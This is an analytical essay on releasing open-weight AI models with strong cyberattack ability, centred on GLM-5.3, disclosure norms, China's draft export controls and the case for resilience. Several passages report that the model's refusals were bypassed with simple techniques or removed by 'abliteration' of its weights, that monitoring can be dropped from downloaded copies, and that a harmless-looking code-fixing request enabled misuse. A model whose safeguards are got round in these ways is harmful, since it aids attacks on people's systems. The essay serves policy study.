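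Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.AI, so he was not a neutral observer.

The table compares Z.AI's steps with the disclosure of the length-check flaw in Inkwell.

| Step | One Inkwell flaw | GLM-5.3 |
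|---|---|---|
| Private warning | The researcher tells Inkwell's maker about the flaw | Z.AI and its partners tell maintainers about the flaws they have found so far |
| Early access | The maker gets the details it needs to write a patch | Selected security partners get to use the model |
| What outsiders know during the delay | Nothing | The model's scores and its planned release date |
| What ends the delay | The patch is ready | About two weeks have passed |
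| After publication | The exploit fails on patched machines | The model can look for flaws that nobody has reported |

Inkwell's maker took two months to write a one-line patch, and the researcher waited for it. Z.AI set a date instead, because no single repair could make its model safe to publish. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) notes that people who report flaws through such lists may ask for at most 14 days of secrecy. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, gives a maximum of 90 days in the same discussion. Z.AI's delay matches the 14-day limit, but that limit is meant for one flaw that somebody has already described, and Z.AI's website listed thousands of flaws.

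The delay may not have covered every version of the model either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI had released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while the full model's were still due. Flash later combined two known flaws into a working exploit.

### What two weeks could fix

On 18 August, four days after the announcement, the website listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Of these, 1,097 were high or critical in severity. The programme had made the details of 53 public and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. ("Disclosed" on this website means made public, whereas on Anthropic's dashboard it means reported to maintainers.)

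A flaw is usually kept secret because no fix is available yet, but a patched flaw may also stay secret if the project asks for extra time for its users to update. Anthropic's programme gives a rough idea of how fast open-source projects repair such flaws. By late May, about 14% of the high and critical flaws it had reported had a patch. If the same share applied to the 1,097 serious flaws on Z.AI's website, about 155 would have had a patch and more than 900 would not.

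Some maintainers had longer than two weeks, because the website already listed more than 2,400 findings on the day it opened. These findings also can't all be attributed to GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI's claim was about its GLM models in general. noze adds that one security company, Clouditera, had submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%, and university laboratories several hundred more, so it treats the numbers as describing a disclosure programme rather than a model.

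Publishing the weights made it harder to keep the remaining flaws secret. A researcher who withholds the details of an Inkwell flaw leaves attackers to find it by their own methods, but Z.AI withheld the details of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and then released the model, which gave attackers the tool that had found them. If one run of the model over a project has a one-in-four chance of finding a particular flaw, and ten attackers each run it once, the chance that at least one finds it is about 94%. When attackers find the same flaws as defenders, the defenders are safe if they have already fixed them. Here most of the fixes were probably still missing, so the overlap helped attackers.

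Some maintainers had concluded months earlier that this kind of secrecy no longer worked. In the April mailing-list discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, agreed and added that the company was already seeing duplicates. Coopersmith reported in May that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several widely used internet name servers seemed to agree.

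OpenAI's own disclosure policy takes the opposite approach and sets no deadline by default, so that developers have time to make repairs. Each position makes sense for some flaws. Early publication does little extra harm if attackers can find the flaw within days, but if they can't, publishing it before there is a patch gives it to them. Secrecy also takes work to maintain. Stanley described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports.

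Software outside the 269 projects got no benefit from the reports. Kumari reports that soon after the weights came out, a few of Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. This is good evidence that many flaws remained to be found, although a less skilled user might have found fewer of them.

### Safeguards on a downloaded model

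Z.AI also meant to use the two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Baptista and Chen list systems for screening risky requests and monitoring what the model does, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Screening and monitoring run separately, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The verified-user programme has the same limit.

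Those refusals were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They also tried *abliteration*, which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing. According to Kumari, the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in later tests by the security company Irregular, the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

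Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's cyber ability had grown "faster than we expected". It doesn't give the results of the two-week review, so it is unclear what finding, if any, would have led the company to wait longer. A researcher who discloses one flaw can easily say what would make them wait longer, because they can test whether the patch works.

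### The argument over GLM-5.3

Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. In a news article republished by traeai, he also calls the Hugging Face break-in a preview of what typical attackers will soon be able to do. Closed OpenAI models had carried out that break-in, and OpenAI sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

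Anthropic published its report on GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In it, Fasano and colleagues argue that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. They grant that GLM-5.3's capabilities can also help defenders. Anthropic, like OpenAI, loses customers if people can download a model nearly as good as its own. jyn, who writes about software, acknowledged this financial motive but thought Anthropic was right about the danger, and considered installing the security fixes the hardest part of the remaining work.

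CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all found the model unusually capable for an open model, so the evidence of its skill doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone. The claim about the head start is also plausible. The head start lasted less than five months, from April to the end of August, and only selected defenders had it. Anthropic chose when it began but didn't control when it ended, because that depended on Z.AI. A private warning about a single flaw can also end early if another researcher publishes the same flaw, but the maker can then at least resolve the problem by finishing one patch.

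People who defend openness have interests as well. Z.AI sells subscriptions to its models for $18 to $168 a month, and giving away the weights attracts developers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article describes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as an advocate of more open American models. Nvidia sells the processors people need to run such models.

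In July, the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" argued for openness on the grounds of national leadership. Leadership in AI may be worth having, but it is a different benefit from better security, and the history of released attack tools is not evidence that openness provides it. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* covered an open letter on the subject under the heading "People Just Say Yay Open Weights".

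Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave the best factual reply to Anthropic. On 6 October, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, since WannaCry appeared only four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. But it is weak evidence about quieter attacks, because espionage often goes undiscovered for months and investigators often can't tell which model an intruder used.

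### China's draft export ban

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) wrote in August that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it chose, and that it evidently had not considered GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thought cyber threats to China's own interests might change its mind.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 prohibitions and 26 restrictions that would require a licence. Expansión's *China busca limitar la exportación de tecnologías de IA* (2026) reports that the technologies China might prohibit include AI for generating and modifying malicious code. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk of attacks on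 critical infrastructure and government systems as a reason. The draft also covers solar and biomedical technology, so another reason may be to protect industries in which China is strong.

China's draft export rules treat very capable general models less strictly than attack tools. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes restrictions on models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best on certain measures. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold, but GLM-5.3, which is better at writing exploits, falls short of it with 753 billion parameters.

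It is also unclear how the rules would affect open releases. According to The Straits Times, they would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. A ban on AI that writes malicious code might still apply to a general-purpose model that writes it well. An export rule is especially awkward for developers of open models, because they can't publish weights for users at home without making them available abroad. A company with a hosted service can at least try to block foreign customers, though this went badly for Anthropic in June.

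The draft was not yet law in the autumn. *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, in The News, reports that companies had to register planned exports of the listed technologies from 16 October, but the ministries took comments until 15 November. Ding and Anderson still called it a proposal in Bloomberg on 17 November.

### Publishing a model with less offensive skill

By then Chinese developers had changed what they released. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its model Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest Qwen model without publishing the full version's weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the draft ban. The companies may also have worried about their reputations, since CrowdStrike had reported in October that Vapor Panda was using a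 DeepSeek model.

Releasing a model with one ability reduced is a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Security researchers have long had a similar option. The person who found the Inkwell flaw could prove it exists by publishing a document whose name crashes the program, while withholding the script that takes over the machine. A skilled attacker could write the missing script, but many others could not.

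How well this works for a model depends on how the developer does it. A model that is only trained to refuse still has the skill, and abliteration can easily bring it back. If the developer leaves hacking material out of the training, an attacker has to teach the model the skill, which takes data, practice tasks and computing power. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

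The evidence suggests that a determined team could undo it. A recent preprint, mentioned by Newsroom America, found that no current method for making open models tamper-resistant withstands every attack. GLM-5.3's gains came from later training alone, though Z.AI has far more expertise and computing power than a criminal gang. But one capable team could retrain a reduced model and publish the result online for everyone else.

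A developer may also find it hard to remove offensive skill while keeping defensive skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. Defenders use exploits too, to check that a flaw is real and to test whether they can detect an attack. A model that can't write exploits is therefore less useful to them, even if it finds flaws just as well.

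Ding and Anderson say that the new Chinese models are better at defense and weaker at offense, but they don't measure either change or how easily retraining would reverse it. Even if the models' offensive skills stay weaker, that doesn't affect the models people already have. The GLM-5.3 model card showed 410,074 downloads in one month, and an attacker who finds Hy4 too weak can use GLM-5.3 instead.

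## The case for openness that accepts the difference

Someone can accept that a model stays useful after flaws are patched, finds new flaws, adapts to its target and works fast, and still think withholding it is the wrong response. This position is easier to understand given that copies of GLM-5.3 are already in circulation.

### Protecting the systems that attackers target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor also led the 2024 assessment of marginal risk. Applied to hacking, their argument is roughly as follows.

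1. Whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.
2. Safeguards inside a model therefore either block legitimate work or fail against people who divide an attack into harmless-looking requests.
3. Limiting who can have a capable model fails once one leaks or somebody else builds its equal.
4. Protection around the systems under attack works whichever model the attacker uses.
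5. Society should therefore rely mainly on protecting those systems, and restricting models will probably do more harm than good.

Their example is a deceptive email. A model asked to write a persuasive message can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the rest of the plan exists only in the attacker's software. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the message regardless of who wrote it. The same problem arises with code. The technique that reportedly led to the June shutdown of Fable 5 was a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which an honest maintainer would also ask for.

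Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two kinds of policy. *Nonproliferation* limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open weights. *Resilience* is a system's capacity to deal with harm, which governments can increase by funding early warning systems, encouraging software makers to use AI and protecting researchers who report problems. A resilient society should be able to withstand shocks such as the theft of a closed model's weights or the release of an open model. They think nonproliferation makes such shocks worse, because people who rely on keeping a model scarce neglect other defences. Nonproliferation also concentrates the market, so a weakness in one popular model affects every product built on it, much as worms spread easily because so many computers ran Windows.

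But their support for open models is conditional. They describe most resilience measures as useful however AI develops, but put open releases in a separate group of measures that could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures "cautiously" and to be ready to change course.

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the example of hacking in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They recall that when worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, defenders responded with better operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments for people who reported flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Fuzzers had already far surpassed unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate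 that keeping AI capabilities scarce gains a few months at most, because open models are only months behind closed ones. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck.

They also concede that attackers were far ahead for a while when worms were new, and that AI might put attackers ahead again. They accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that restricting the most advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run".

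The best answer to their argument is that a provider can have information that its model lacks. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch what an account does over several weeks and close it, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* makes this case for restricting Mythos Preview, while accepting that the restriction is temporary and gains time. The third premise shows only that restriction ends. The restriction on Mythos Preview lasted almost five months, and its value depends on what defenders did in that time.

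Resilience is slow to build. Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on it underwhelming, and explain that it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. If resilience takes years to build and restriction lasts months, a government that wants resilience has a reason to want those months as well. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that restriction makes people complacent. Project Glasswing is some evidence against this, because Anthropic used the period of limited access to search for flaws, though most of the flaws it found in open-source software had yet to be fixed.

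### A general model in defenders' hands

Hugging Face bases its case for openness on the breadth of a model's abilities. Its April 2026 essay attributes the success of Mythos Preview to a system that combined the model with large amounts of computing power, purpose-built software and some freedom to act. Others, including attackers, can build such systems, but a defender can use the same general abilities to find a flaw, explain it and write the patch. With an open model, a company can do this on its own machines, adapt the model to its private data and inspect the records of what the model did. The essay concludes that openness narrows the gap between attackers and defenders, since attackers will have comparable systems anyway.

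There is some evidence that the surrounding system matters this much. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an April 2026 paper in which a mid-tier open model, connected to software that coordinated several agents, found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. That result should encourage any defender who can build such software, but a skilled attacker could build it too.

The essay also observes that models increasingly help people understand compiled programs without the source code, so keeping code secret protects it less than before. Hugging Face treats this as a reason to prefer open code, but it also weakens the essay's case. A main reason Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to gain more from automation was that defenders have better access to their own systems, and that advantage shrinks if attackers can work from the compiled version. The essay also notes that much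 old device software is closed and no longer maintained. Attackers with a good model could learn to read this software, and nobody would be there to patch it.

Critics answer that an attacker needs only one success, while defenders must finish and install many fixes. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) add that an attacker can usually adjust a failed exploit and try again, but a failed automatic patch may break something people depend on, so defenders have to test each patch, resolve conflicts with other software and install it everywhere. They cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy fixes. They also reviewed 183 papers and found no demonstrated effect of AI on developing or installing repairs. The finding about development is now out of date, since companies have used Claude to patch many of their own flaws, but installing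 patches on other people's machines remains slow.

Suppose an office has 40 patches to install and a 98% chance of installing each one in time. The chance that it installs all 40 in time is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45%, so an attacker who can test for every gap will find one more often than not.

But attackers rarely want only to break in. An attacker who then needs five more steps, each with an 80% chance of going unnoticed, has about a 33% chance of completing all five unnoticed. The defender needs to notice only one step, and a model that can read logs quickly, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face after the July break-in, makes that more likely. The critics' point therefore applies best to organisations where nobody is watching the network.

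Speed is another difficulty for Hugging Face's position. The essay recommends *semi-autonomous* agents, which can take only actions that people have specified in advance and need human approval for certain steps. This is a reasonable precaution against agents that exceed their instructions. But the essay also calls security a race, and defenders who wait for approval may fall behind attackers whose agents don't need it.

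### Removing whole classes of flaw

If software is built so that it can't contain a certain kind of flaw, no model, however general, can find one there. Advocates of this approach, which Cable and Black had recommended under the name "secure by design", conclude that it could allow society to cope with widely available models.

A *memory-safe* language, such as Rust, automatically checks that data fits the space set aside for it. If Inkwell's programmers had used one, the length-check flaw might still have let a document with an overlong name stop the program, but it could not have let the document take over the machine. The same check would have covered every other place where Inkwell copies data into memory, including places that neither the maker nor an attacker had examined.

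Android is the best large-scale example. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50. It achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code unchanged. This was enough because new code contains a disproportionate share of the flaws, which is also consistent with the decline in reports of old flaws in OpenBSD. But the change took five years at a company that controls its own operating system, and it doesn't protect phones that no longer receive updates.

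Memory-safe languages also don't prevent many attacks, including those that use default passwords and wrong permissions, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. Safer default settings can prevent some of these. A printer can, for example, refuse to work until its owner chooses a new password. Changing defaults on existing products can be slow, as it was when Microsoft responded to Mimikatz.

Organisations can make some changes of this kind without waiting for software makers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* recommends dividing networks into sections, blocking unexpected outgoing connections and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures make an attack harder whichever flaw the attacker uses. TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* compares such changes to the introduction of chip-and-PIN cards, which made fraud in shops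 harder. But a chip can't stop someone from using a stolen card number online, and attackers who can no longer exploit memory errors may similarly target passwords and people.

Safer languages and settings probably offer the most durable protection against a general attacker, but they are a poor reason to release a model now. Open models follow closed ones within months, while replacing the software in use takes many years. These methods also protect people equally well whether or not a developer publishes a model's weights. Both open and closed models could speed up the work by helping programmers translate old code.

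### Defenders without a security team

Restricted access tends to benefit organisations that are already well protected. Most town councils and rural water companies, for example, had no chance of joining Project Glasswing. Attackers with money can look for substitutes, so these smaller defenders may be the last to get a capable model. On this argument, publishing the weights is both fairer and safer, because it gives the weakest defenders a tool they could not otherwise get.

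Some practitioners share the hope behind this argument. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who work in national security, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Some respondents hoped that AI would help small and medium-sized defenders of critical infrastructure keep up with basic maintenance. Others expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor organisations while making crime cheaper. One saw the greatest danger at "under-resourced operators of essential services", such as water, rural power and municipal systems.

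A free model may be of little use to such an operator. Suppose a small hospital has one technician who can spend ten hours a week on security. An open model examines its network and reports 200 problems, each of which takes two hours to check and fix. The technician would need 40 weeks to get through the list, and a better model might only make it longer. An agent could make the repairs, but somebody would still have to check that it hadn't disabled a medical device. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, doubts that security improvements at the largest organisations will reach the rest, and expects the "long tail" of others to stay unpatched for years. Volunteer software maintainers have the same shortage of time.

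A better version of the argument relies on intermediaries. Security companies, universities and volunteer groups could use an open model to build cheap services for thousands of small organisations, without having to persuade a developer that they deserve access. University laboratories have already contributed to Z.AI's disclosure programme. Vetted access to a closed model could support the same services if it were granted to people who help small defenders as well as to large firms. But Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models after the July attack shows that hosted services can fail even an expert organisation. Whether the model is open or closed, somebody would have to pay for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, which they say will not happen without investment and planning.

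### What experts expect

Several surveys have asked security specialists whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Potter and colleagues emailed people they knew in AI and security and asked them to pass the questions on. Of the 129 who opened the survey, 34 finished it. The company Kai ran a larger survey of chief security officers, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026).

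| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | At most 46 people per question | How will advanced AI shift the balance? | Towards attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts | Which side will AI favour in the near term? | 57% said attackers |
| Kai | 500 chief security officers | Who has the advantage now? | 63% said attackers, 18% defenders |

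The figures from Potter and colleagues describe the size of the expected shift, not the share of experts who expected one. It is hard to say how a shift of 31.7% would translate into actual break-ins. The respondents probably answered before the jump in hacking ability in late 2025.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the IST survey ran between late April and mid-July 2026, after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Its 57% represents 24 of the people who chose to answer the optional questions on cybersecurity. Of everyone who answered those questions, 81% thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability listed within five years, so most evidently expected both sides to get better. Kai's sample is much larger, but its question doesn't separate the effect of AI from any advantage attackers already had. Kai also uses the result to argue for AI-powered defence.

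Expert reviews reach similar conclusions. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* expects more danger soon, but says defenders may gain an advantage later if they can combine searching, patching and detection into one continuous process. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders.

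None of these results directly answers the question of whether developers should publish weights, because the questions concern AI in general. Someone who expects AI to favour attackers for two years might want to withhold models during that time, or to give every defender the best model immediately.

### What evidence would change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that better tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, and that restricting these tools would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. They want people to judge AI by the balance between attack and defence, not by offensive ability alone. A higher score for writing exploits would therefore not change their position by itself, but lasting evidence that attackers were gaining more than defenders should. They do not say how large the attackers' advantage would have to be or how long it would have to last. Since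 they now expect that the balance might tip towards attackers for a while, a year in which attackers gained more could fit either their view or their critics'.

Saxe's argument offers a clearer test. A sharp rise in breaches would count against him, provided that investigators could measure it.

Among the critics, Potter and colleagues name developments that could move the advantage to defenders over time, including early access for defenders, AI-written patches that a computer can verify, and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. Their reasoning implies that a large fall in the time between finding a flaw and installing its fix would be important evidence of this shift, particularly if hospitals improved as much as technology companies.

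Other critics set a standard that no test before release could meet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, anyone who requires proof of safety would have to withhold every capable model indefinitely. A less demanding critic could learn from open models already in use. If GLM-5.3 circulated for a year or two without a measurable rise in successful attacks, there would be less reason to worry about releasing a slightly stronger model, though this would reveal little about a much stronger one.
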